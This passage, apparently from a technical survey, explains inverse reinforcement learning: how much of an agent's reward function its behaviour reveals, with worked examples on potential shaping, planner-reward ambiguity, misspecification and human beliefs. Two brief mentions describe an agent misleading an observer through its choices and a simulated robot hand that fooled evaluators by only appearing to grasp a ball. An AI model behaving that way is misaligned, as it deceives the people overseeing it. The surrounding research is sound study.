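In their simulations, an agent moves around a grid of 10 by 10 cells, and the learner then acts on a second grid where each arrow moves it in the opposite direction. Some versions also change the starting point or the discount factor, or close off some cells. Lazzati and Metelli compared the centroid's policy with one designed to match, as closely as possible, how often the agent was in each cell and took each action there. The two policies were similar. Under both, the learner tried to repeat the agent's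 actions in the cells the agent had visited, but the centroid's policy weighted these cells equally, while the other gave more weight to cells the agent had visited more often or earlier.

The centroid preserves the agent's actions, which may not be what the agent cared about. Suppose the agent in the two-state example acts by pressing buttons and always presses the left one, which leads to B. The centroid then gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button in either state. If someone swaps the buttons' wires, a learner with this reward will keep pressing the left button and end up in A. That would suit an agent who liked the left button but not one who liked being in B, and the original behaviour fits both.

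For maximum entropy, the centroid is the logarithm of the choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust use this logarithm as an example of a trivial estimate that fits any behaviour perfectly but differs from the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that Fu and colleagues had already found that it could cause errors in new environments, but they defend it as the best choice on average for an observer who knows nothing more. An observer who knows that the reward depends only on the state can do better. In that case, B must be at least as good as A, so the learner should switch to the right button unless the agent is indifferent.

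## How much of the reward function behaviour determines

Suppose the agent with the two buttons, left for B and right for A, presses left 90% of the time in both states, and we have watched it long enough to know this policy perfectly. As before, it may like being in B, or it may like the left button itself. It may even dislike B but like the button enough to press it anyway. Each explanation can account for the 90% exactly, so a longer record of the same behaviour can't show which one is correct.

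### Potential shaping

Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. This change, potential shaping, adds the following total to the discounted reward of a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, and its first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The total discounted reward of every path from s₀ therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same, including which one is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this holds in every environment.

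Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, A has potential 0 and B has potential 10. Moving from A to B now adds 9 to the reward, each step staying in B subtracts 1, and moving back to A subtracts 10. An agent that moves from A to B and stays there gains 9 at once and loses 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 afterwards, so its total discounted reward is unchanged.

The behaviour of an agent that always acts optimally determines even less of its reward function, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. We can choose any value for each state, then set the rewards so that the agent's best actions achieve exactly these values and every other action falls short. The shortfall can be any size, so an action the agent avoids could be slightly worse than its choice or far worse.

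### One free number per state

An agent that randomises reveals more, because the frequencies depend on how much better one action is than another. Under the maximum causal entropy rule, the agent takes action a in state s with probability

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

Here λ is the noise level, and V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ) is the long-run value of being in s. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

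r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that behaviour gives no information about V at all. We can replace it with any function ν of the state, and the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

produces exactly the observed policy. Every reward that produces this policy has this form.

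To see why any ν works, suppose that the agent's value function is ν. Then Q(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + ν(s). Because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, the formula for V returns ν(s). The equation for V has only one solution, so ν is the agent's value function under this reward.

With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 400 independent numbers, because the fifth probability in each state follows from the other four. That leaves 100 free numbers, one for each state.

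For the agent with the buttons, let λ = 1 and ν(A) = 0. These three choices of ν(B) give three rewards that fit its behaviour perfectly:

| ν(B) | Right in A | Left in A | Right in B | Left in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.30 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 2.44 | −2.30 | −2.30 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| −5 | −2.30 | 4.39 | −7.30 | −0.61 |

In the first row, only the button matters, and pressing left is worth 2.20 more than pressing right. In the second, only the state matters, and being in B is worth 2.44 more than being in A. In the third, the agent gets 6.70 more for pressing left but 5 less for being in B. In every row, the bonus for pressing left plus 0.9 times the bonus for being in B equals ln 9, or about 2.20. Behaviour determines this sum but not how it divides between the two bonuses. The other free number is harmless because raising ν(A) and ν(B) by the same amount only adds a constant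 to every reward.

If the observer knows that rewards depend only on the state, the bonus for pressing left is zero and R(B) − R(A) is (ln 9)/0.9 ≈ 2.44, the same as the earlier maximum entropy estimate. If the noise level were 2 instead of 1, the difference would be 4.88 and the agent would behave the same way. The choice rule is also an assumption. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that no simple rule will fully describe how people's preferences lead to their behaviour.

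Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum entropy methods implicitly treat ν as constant, as in the first row of the table. This amounts to assuming that the agent is myopic, so that its preference for an action comes entirely from the immediate reward.

### The same result in economics

Economists had already found this ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice models, which include unobserved influences on the agent's utility. When these influences are independent and follow an extreme-value distribution, the models give the same choice probabilities as maximum entropy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that two payoff functions give the same choice probabilities only if they differ by a shaping term. Cao and colleagues published the corresponding result for inverse reinforcement learning in 2021.

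Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines is a standard example. His estimation method re-solves the whole decision problem for each guess at the payoffs. If six variables describe the state and the observer divides each into ten steps, the problem has a million states.

To remove the free numbers, economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state. In Rust's model this action is replacing the engine, and the cost of a new engine is part of the model's specification. If an action a₀ always has a reward of zero, the formula for r becomes

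V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − λ log π(a₀|s)

where the expectation assumes that the agent takes a₀. This equation contains no unknown except V and has only one solution. Once the observer has V, the rewards of the other actions follow.

If pressing right is worth zero in both states, then V(A) = 0.9V(A) + 2.30, so V(A) is about 23, and so is V(B). Pressing left must then be worth 2.20 in either state. If instead staying put (pressing right in A and left in B) is worth zero, the same equation implies that moving from A to B is worth 22 and moving back is worth −22.

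Kang calls this assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is true as long as the agent's situation stays the same. If the discount factor fell to 0.5, the agent would still press left 90% of the time under the first reward, but over 99.9% of the time under the second. Rawat and Rust's warning about fixing a reward at the wrong level applies here, because a zero that the economist picked for convenience, unlike an invoice for an engine, is not evidence about the reward.

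### Rewards that depend only on the state

The data can contradict the assumption that actions don't matter in themselves. If the agent pressed left 90% of the time in A but only 60% of the time in B, its behaviour in A would require R(B) − R(A) to be 2.44, while its behaviour in B would require 0.45. No reward that depends only on the state fits both. If the reward can also depend on the action, the maximum entropy model fits any policy that gives every action some chance, so, like Ng and Russell's inequalities, it can't test whether the agent maximises reward.

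Even when a state-only reward fits, it may not be the only one. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some state. Two states linked to a third also count as linked to each other. If the outcomes of actions are certain, behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. The same condition applies with random outcomes if each state offers enough actions that differ sufficiently from one another.

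A and B are linked, because the agent can reach both from A. The condition fails for someone who spends every day at one of two workplaces and every night at one of two homes. The workplaces are linked with each other, and so are the homes, but no workplace is linked with a home. With a discount factor of 0.9, we can add 9 to the reward of both workplaces and subtract 10 from the reward of both homes without changing any decision, because the 9 added each day cancels the 10 subtracted the following night, which is discounted to 9. The observer can learn which workplace this person prefers, but not whether they like days more than nights.

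Fu and colleagues' 2018 adversarial method is designed to separate the reward from the shaping term during training. Its classifier scores each step with g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to be the reward and h the potential. Kang shows that when training succeeds perfectly, this score equals log π(a|s), which the observer could have estimated directly from choice frequencies. The function g then equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the outcomes of actions are certain, and every state is linked to the others and reachable in one step from somewhere. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity can return. The reward can therefore be identified because of the assumptions about it and the environment, and the adversarial training adds no information.

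### Watching the agent in a second setting

The observer can avoid such assumptions by seeing how the agent behaves when its situation changes. Suppose that the agent's discount factor falls to 0.5, or that someone swaps the buttons' wires so that left leads to A. The three rewards then give different chances of pressing left:

| What the agent likes | Original setting | Discount factor 0.5 | Wires swapped |
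|---|---|---|---|
| The left button | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Being in B | 90% | 77% | 10% |
| The left button, but not B | 90% | 98.5% | over 99.9% |

With a discount factor of 0.5, behaviour reveals the bonus for pressing left plus 0.5 times the bonus for being in B. In the original setting, where the discount factor was 0.9, it revealed the first bonus plus 0.9 times the second, so the two equations together determine both bonuses. Cao and colleagues prove that two settings generally determine the whole reward function up to a constant if the settings differ enough and the agent has the same reward function and a known noise level in both.

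*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains what "enough" means in terms of shaping. If one potential in the first setting and another in the second both turn the true reward into the same new function, the observer can't rule that function out, because it fits all the behaviour. This happens with the person who has two workplaces and two homes. Changing the routes between them or the discount factor doesn't help, because days still alternate with nights and the person never gets to trade a day for a night.

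Settings that differ only slightly identify the reward in theory, but in practice they require very many observations. Suppose that in the second setting each button has a 1% chance of leading to the wrong state. An agent that likes the left button would still press it 90% of the time, and one that likes being in B would press it 89.6% of the time. An observer would need over 20,000 presses for the difference to reach even two standard errors.

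A deadline can also provide the information that a second setting would. Suppose the agent knows which press is its last and receives no reward for the state where it ends up. If it only likes being in B, it has no reason to prefer either button on that press and will choose left half the time. If it likes the left button itself, it will still choose left 90% of the time. Cao and colleagues show that when the reward stays the same until the deadline and the observer knows the final payoff, behaviour at different distances from the deadline can determine the reward up to a constant. For this to hold, the agent must be able to reach every state, and its possible action sequences must divide its time between the states in sufficiently varied ways.

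The observer can also ask for comparisons. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares short pieces of behaviour, such as one press of the left button in A and one press of the right, and makes errors that follow the logit formula. If the observer knows the noise level and has unlimited answers about every pair of pieces, the answers determine the reward of every possible step exactly. Answers without errors would determine less, because they show only how the person ranks the pieces.

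### Assuming that the reward is simple

If rewards can change over time, the policy leaves one number in the reward function undetermined for every state at every step, or 5,000 numbers for 100 states and 50 steps. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) narrows the possibilities by looking for the simplest reward that fits, using two definitions of simplicity.

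The first is that the reward changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the longest final stretch of behaviour that one fixed reward can explain, then repeats this on the earlier steps. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes, and the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

The second assumption is that a few features, which the observer doesn't know in advance, account for the reward at every step. If we write the rewards at each step as a column of a table, the number of features needed is the rank of the table. Minimising rank is hard, so the method minimises a convex substitute.

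Suppose the agent presses left 90% of the time on every press, including the last. An unchanging reward under which the agent likes the left button would explain this. So would a reward under which the agent likes only being in B until the last press, when it starts to like the button too. The behaviour is equally consistent with both. The first definition picks the unchanging reward, and most people would agree, but this is a judgement about which rewards are plausible.

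### What a finite record adds

An observer with a finite record has to estimate the policy from the share of visits on which the agent took each action. If the agent pressed left 90 times out of 100, the estimated sum of the bonuses is 2.20, with a standard error of about 0.33. After 10,000 presses with the same share to the left, the standard error is 0.033. If we plot the bonus for pressing left against the bonus for being in B, the rewards that fit the estimate lie along a straight line. More data reduce the uncertainty about where the line is, but not about which point on it is the agent's reward.

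If the observer has the wrong transition probabilities, the line will have the wrong slope. For example, if each button leads to the wrong state one time in 20 and the observer thinks it never does, the observer will calculate the state-only value of R(B) − R(A) as 2.44 instead of 2.71.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how quickly such errors shrink when the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded paths. If some choice of weights reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the learner's paths differ from the agent's, falls at the same rate. Earlier bounds on the error in fitting the agent's behaviour shrank only in proportion to 1/√n, so a tenfold improvement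 took 100 times as many paths rather than ten times as many. If an exact fit is possible and the outcomes of actions are certain, the average divergence in large samples is about d/(2n), or 0.005 for ten features and 1,000 paths, and no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights.

These guarantees apply only to the part of the reward that behaviour determines. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that no two lists of weights produce the same behaviour, which excludes the shaping ambiguity. They also measure an error in the weights by how much it affects behaviour. After 100 presses, the standard error of the estimated reward is nearly ten times as large for an agent that presses left 99.9% of the time as for one that does so 90% of the time, because changing the first agent's reward barely changes what it does. Their measure therefore treats such an error as small. This suits an observer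 who wants to copy the agent, but for one who wants to know its reward, the estimate may still be far off.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that fitting the policy directly achieves the same 1/n rate when a simple formula describes the policy. They recommend inferring the reward when it is simple but the policy it produces is not. They have not tested these theoretical results in experiments.

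Rare actions cause a more basic problem. An action the agent takes 0.1% of the time has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 visits to a state. Its estimated probability is then zero, and the reward formula includes the logarithm of that probability, which is minus infinity.

Behaviour determines even less about the rewards of states that the agent never visits. A maximum entropy agent takes every action with some probability, so it eventually visits every state it can reach, and only the rewards of unreachable states are completely undetermined. But an optimal agent may never visit some of the states it can reach. Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and an optimal agent starts in B and always stays there, although it could move to A. The observer learns that A is no better than B, since otherwise the agent would have moved. However, A could be almost as good as B or far worse,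 and watching the agent stay in B for longer would not help the observer tell which.

### Several imperfect agents

The limits that Kim and colleagues place on each agent's shortfall can reveal something that perfect behaviour can't.

To see this, suppose that the rewards of A and B are non-negative, depend only on the state and add up to 1, and let x be the reward of B. A perfect agent that starts in A, moves to B and stays there shows only that x is at least 0.5. Suppose instead that a commuter starts in A and switches state at every step, and we know that the commuter earns at most 0.1 less per step than a perfect agent would, on average and with later steps discounted as usual. If B were much better than A, spending nearly half the time in A would lose more than that, so x is at most 0.62. By the same reasoning, x is at least 0.39. A second agent that always goes to B, and whose shortfall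 is at most 0.05, raises the lower bound to 0.47, so the two agents together narrow the range even though neither has to be optimal.

Kim and colleagues give a condition under which a new agent is certain to narrow the set of candidate rewards. They scale rewards to add up to 1 over all pairs of a state and an action. Suppose the earlier agents used 50 such pairs between them. A reward of 1/50 on each of these pairs and zero elsewhere makes all of those agents optimal, so it is among the candidates. A new agent that spends 20% of its discounted time on other pairs falls short by 0.2/50 = 0.004 under this reward. If we know the new agent's true shortfall is smaller than 0.004, we can rule this reward out.

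Two theorems also bound how wrong the remaining rewards can be. In the first, if some mixture of the agents divides its time between states and actions almost as the best policy does, and the limits on the agents' shortfalls are small, then the best policy is close to optimal under every remaining reward. The second requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some agent's shortfall under that reward would exceed its limit, but it doesn't need any agents close to the best policy.

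In a version of their grid experiment, each new agent knew one more portal than the last. Under the recovered reward, the truly best policy fell short by 0.428 with one agent and by 0.002 with 20. With maximum entropy, the shortfall went from 0.594 to 0.330. The twentieth agent was optimal, so this test was easier than the one in which every agent knew a single portal. The guarantees also depend on correct limits, since a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the learned reward performs.

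### Using the reward under new dynamics

Skalse and colleagues compare the ambiguity a source of data leaves about the reward function with what the observer needs to know. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer. Almost every source they study is good enough for finding an optimal policy in the environment where the observer collected the data. The notable exception is comparisons without errors, which don't reveal enough about how much better one option is than another when outcomes are random.

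Potential shaping in its original form uses the state the agent actually reaches. It leaves optimal behaviour unchanged even when the dynamics change, as long as the discount factor stays the same, because the shaping terms cancel along every path. But a reward that depends only on the current state and action can include only the average of γΦ(s′) under the old transition probabilities. When those probabilities change, the average is no longer correct and the terms stop cancelling, so the three rewards for the button presser gave different predictions once the wires were swapped.

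Letting the reward depend on the next state introduces a different ambiguity. Suppose that the left button leads to B 95% of the time and to A 5% of the time, and that we somehow know a press is worth 1 on average. Each row of this table fits:

| Reward for reaching B | Reward for reaching A | Average at 95% and 5% | Average at 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −18 | 1 | 0 |

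If the button becomes slightly less reliable, the average reward could be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, even slightly, we can choose any average reward in the new environment and find a reward function that produces it and fits the old behaviour perfectly. If the wires are swapped, every press leads to a step that never occurred in the original record, so the record contains no direct evidence about that step's reward.

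This is a worst case, because the theorem allows rewards as strange as the last row's 18-point penalty for an outcome barely different from the alternative. An observer with good reason to believe that rewards depend only on the state can conclude that R(B) − R(A) is 2.44, however the buttons are wired.

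## Agents that may not be maximising well

The estimate that the button presser prefers B to A by 2.44 assumes that it presses the better button more often. If it tends to press the worse one, the same 90% implies a preference of −2.44. Similarly, a chess player who loses in ten moves may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well.

### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns R into behaviour, with all the agent's biases and mistakes included. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

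For the two-state agent that always goes to B, each of these pairs produces exactly the observed behaviour:

| Planner | Reward for being in B | Reward for being in A |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward | 1 | 0 |
| Minimises reward | −1 | 0 |
| Ignores reward and always goes to B | any number | any number |

Because of planners like the last one, every reward function is compatible with every policy. For example, suppose there are only three candidate rewards: B is better, A is better, or they are equal. The agent has four deterministic policies, and a planner assigns one of them to each reward, so there are 4³ = 64 planners and 192 pairs of a planner and a reward. Seeing the agent always go to B rules out 144 pairs, leaving 48, 16 for each reward. If all the pairs were equally likely at the start, the three rewards are still equally likely.

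An assistant acting on the agent's behalf can't avoid this problem by hedging. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall. If each button press is worth between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the largest possible shortfall is 20, so every policy could fall short by at least 10.

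### Why watching longer doesn't help

Seeing the agent in a second setting can resolve many of the earlier ambiguities. If someone swaps the buttons' wires and the agent switches from left to right, the observer learns that it was choosing B, not the left button. But an agent that maximises a reward of 1 for B and one that minimises a reward of −1 for B would both switch. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour the same in every environment. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore assume from the start that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state, and the observer still cannot determine the agent's reward.

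The mistake also does more harm than confusing two rewards that differ by potential shaping, because those rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour. Here, an assistant that picks the wrong pair will work hard to keep the agent out of B.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

Mindermann and Armstrong's main claim is that a preference for simpler explanations isn't enough to rule out the minimiser, which most people would reject as contrived. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

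The first half of their argument is a proof that the degenerate pairs are at most a fixed number of bits longer than the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Running the simplest pair's planner on its reward gives the policy. A little more code turns the policy into a planner that ignores reward, paired with a reward of zero. Similar code produces a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. Reversing two signs also changes the length of any pair by at most a fixed amount. The proof needs a programming language in which these operations are short, since someone could design a language in which the intended pair is the single symbol 0. Mindermann and Armstrong extend the result to complexity measures that also count computing time.

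The second half is a conjecture that the intended pair, the one that matches our judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One reason is that it must specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and even one person's assessment of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Nobody has found a simple rule for separating wants from errors either, despite centuries of trying.

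These are good reasons to think the intended pair is long, but the conjecture requires it to be longer than the shortest program for the behaviour, and it might be that program. Suppose the button presser visits 1,000 rooms, each wired at random. A list of its presses takes about 1,000 bits, while the rule "press the button that leads to B" is much shorter. If human behaviour is similar, its shortest description may include human goals, and each degenerate pair would have to contain that description plus some extra code. Under the usual simplicity prior, every extra bit halves the probability. Twenty extra bits would make a degenerate pair about a million times less likely, even though 20 bits is tiny compared with the length of a program for a human being.

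So the conjecture could be false, and simplicity might then rule out the planner that ignores reward. The sign of the reward is harder to recover. Software that minimises costs is about as long as software that maximises rewards, so the minimiser may be a few bits longer or shorter than the maximiser. In the 1,000 rooms, simplicity gives the observer good evidence that the agent steers towards B, but not that it wants to be there. Also, the shortest program for a human brain might not divide into a planner and a reward.

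Physics has a similar ambiguity. We could put the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. This description gives the same predictions as the usual one, so the ambiguity doesn't matter to anyone who only wants to predict what will happen, but it would matter to someone who had to favour one part of the description over the other, as an assistant does when it tries to serve an agent's wants and correct its errors.

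### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which observation alone can't supply. They argue that people must already share many of these assumptions, because we often agree about who is being irrational.

Even a weak assumption about the agent's competence can make its choices informative. Suppose that, whatever its reward, the agent never does worse than it would by tossing a coin. This excludes the minimiser and the planner that goes to B whatever its reward, since that planner would do worse than a coin toss if A were better. The observer can again conclude that B is at least as good as A.

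Stronger assumptions give more precise answers but can be wrong about particular people. Suppose a walker is three steps from a prize worth 1 and eight steps from a prize worth 10, and goes to the nearer one because she plans only four steps ahead. An observer who assumes perfect planning and a discount factor of 0.9 per step will conclude that the far prize is worth at most 1/0.9⁵ ≈ 1.69 times the near one. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes the same error with a short-sighted agent in a simulated grid. In randomly generated decision problems and a simulated driving task, the paper compares an observer who knows the type of irrationality with one who always assumes noisy rationality. Using the wrong model harmed the observer's inferences far more than the irrationality itself did.

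An observer can estimate a utility function better from an irrational agent than from an optimal one if the observer knows the agent's type of irrationality, according to a 2021 result by Chan and colleagues cited in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022). This is because the observer can use the pattern of the agent's errors to infer how much better one option is than another.

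An observer can also try to learn the biases. If we know what someone wants in one task, their behaviour there is evidence about their planner, which we can use to interpret a task where we don't know what they want. We could offer the walker a prize for solving mazes, find that she looks four steps ahead, and use that to correct our estimate of what she wants. Rawat and Rust give an example from tennis, where economists can assume that the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. If they also restrict the form of the server's beliefs, they can infer what the server thinks will happen after each choice. The method depends on the person caring about the known reward and using the same planner in both tasks.

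Results so far are not very encouraging for an observer who knows little in advance. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn general biases from behaviour across similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. One starting point in that line of work is that the planner is close to noisily rational, which is itself a normative assumption.

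Another proposal, from the discussion of the online essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, is to give most weight to what people say about how they want their lives to go. This assumes that anything a person does may be a mistake except making those statements. One participant objects that he is almost certainly mistaken about how he wants his life to go. For instance, he wants an AI not to manipulate him only because he doesn't know how to let it change his mind safely. An agent that knows someone is watching may also try to mislead the observer through its choices or answers.

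The agent's internals are a further source of evidence, because programs that behave identically can work differently. In an example from an appendix to Mindermann and Armstrong's paper, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who seems confident. She would call if she wanted the money and expected to win because of her cards, but also if she wanted to flatter Bob by losing and expected to lose because of his confidence. If Alice were a program we could read, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, which would suggest that she wants the money. But we would still have to establish that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance, which is much harder in a brain, because it has no labels.

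Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest replacing simplicity with resource rationality, the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and computing power. On this view, the walker plans four steps ahead because planning further takes more effort. The assumption gives more weight to decisions people made after long thought. It also favours explanations in which people are trying to get what they want, which makes the minimiser implausible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that resource rationality may avoid Mindermann and Armstrong's problem. It is also a normative assumption, though a more appealing one than most.

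### What the agent believes

Some apparent mistakes are sensible choices based on false beliefs. If the button presser wrongly thinks that the left button leads to A, it may press left to reach A. Hong and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Reddy and colleagues, who inferred people's rewards more accurately by learning how those people thought their environment worked.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies the idea to people who score an AI system's behaviour. It describes a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they gave good scores to the wrong behaviour. If we know what an evaluator believed, we can attribute the score to grasping instead of to what the hand actually did.

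Lang and Forré represent an evaluator's belief as a list of features and how strongly she thinks each one is present. To get her score, they multiply each strength by the feature's value and add up the results. Suppose she gives 5 to a video in which she thinks the hand grasped the ball, and 2 to one in which she thinks it grasped the ball and knocked over a cup. Knocking over the cup must then be worth −3. But if every video leads her to believe in both events or neither, her scores show only that the two together are worth 2. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the linear span of her beliefs across all the videos includes every combination of features that can really occur. Their paper is theoretical, and in practice nobody has a list of the features a person uses, so they also study models flexible enough to include the true one. They propose building these from large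 pretrained AI models.

An agent can also have beliefs about what is valuable. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that fish feel as much pain as mammals and a 50% chance that they feel none, while Bob is certain that they feel half as much as mammals. If both weigh pain in the same way, they will make the same choices about fish. But if a biologist settled the question, Alice's behaviour could change while Bob's did not, so helping Alice may mean finding out the answer for her. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats the agent's whole model of the world as only partly revealed by behaviour, and examines which actions remain possible in new situations given that uncertainty.

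### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model can change the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how far an agent may depart from the standard models before the inference fails. Assuming the wrong noise level, for example, is harmless because it only scales the inferred rewards up or down, so they still rank all policies correctly.

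Other errors, such as having the discount factor even slightly wrong, are more dangerous. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Unrelated rewards are typically about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that a slightly wrong discount factor can leave the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one.

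Their three-state example shows how this happens. An agent can go straight to its destination or take a detour through a middle state. Going straight is worth 1, the detour is worth nothing, and the agent goes straight. Its discount factor is 0.9, but the observer thinks it is 0.89. The observer could infer a reward that also subtracts 890 for entering the middle state and adds 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.89 the two amounts cancel, so this reward fits the behaviour perfectly. At 0.9 they add 10 to the detour's value, so an assistant that maximises this reward with the correct discount factor will take the detour.

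The theorem covers the worst case, and few people have wants like these. If we know that neither amount can exceed 10, the same error changes the value of the detour by at most 0.1. That is too little to matter when going straight is better by 1, but it could matter if the difference were only 0.05. To be safe, the observer has to know both that rewards aren't huge and that the differences the agent cares about aren't tiny.

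Errors about the environment can be just as harmful. Skalse and Abate describe a grid in which an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. A reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move averages 1, the same as a reward of 1 for all three moves. If the observer wrongly believes that the agent always moves straight right when it tries to move right, the two rewards look like opposites, −1 and 1.

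They also prove that under any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, arbitrarily small changes in the observed behaviour can nearly reverse the inferred ranking of policies. For example, a button presser with a bonus of 0.02 for pressing left presses left 50.5% of the time, and one with a bonus of −0.02 does so 49.5% of the time, so a bias of one percentage point is enough to confuse the two.

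Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They do prove a negative result of their own, that when actions are continuous, a tiny bias placed at exactly the actions the observer happens to see can make the inferred reward badly wrong. But real biases are unlikely to be so inconveniently placed. Their main theorem bounds the average squared error in the reward's parameters by

(2/c) × D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's true behaviour and the model's prediction given the true reward, averaged over the states the agent visits. The number c measures how strongly the data favour the best-fitting reward over its neighbours.

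For example, suppose the bonus for pressing left is 1.99. The observer's model then predicts 88% left presses, but a small bias raises the true figure to 90%. The observer infers a bonus of 2.20, so the squared error is about 0.04. The divergence is 0.002. With c at 0.076, which suits this agent, the theorem's upper bound on the squared error is 0.05. For an agent that presses left 99.9% of the time, c is only about 0.001, and the same divergence would give a bound of 4.

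The theorem requires c to be positive for all possible rewards. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which a condition of this kind fails. But in their experiments on grids and a lunar landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward, either with simulated biases or with a bias taken from real people's play.

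The two papers measure different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues treat bonuses of 0.02 and −0.02 as almost the same, while Skalse and Abate treat them as opposites. If the assistant's task is to press the same buttons, Hong and colleagues' measure is more sensible, since an agent that barely cares loses little from the wrong choice. But they acknowledge that some new environments greatly amplify small errors in the reward. They also assume that behaviour identifies a single reward, which excludes the discount example.

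A good fit doesn't show that the agent is maximising well, since the maximum entropy method can fit almost any policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the method returns a definite reward even for an agent that doesn't choose as the method assumes, but that this reward need not be the agent's own.

### Choices without a fixed utility function

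Everything so far assumes that the agent has a reward function, even if it pursues that reward badly, and some critics doubt this. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1977 that people often act from commitment, doing what they think they should even when it makes them worse off, so their choices need not reveal what is good for them. He later described a polite guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two but leaves the last one. The guest's choices break the rule that an option acceptable in a large menu must stay acceptable in a smaller one that still includes it, although nothing is wrong with the guest's reasoning.

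We can repair the example by treating "an apple" and "the last apple" as different options. But with enough distinctions like this, no choice can contradict another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a related example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to every other fits perfectly but is useless for predicting what the person will buy next.

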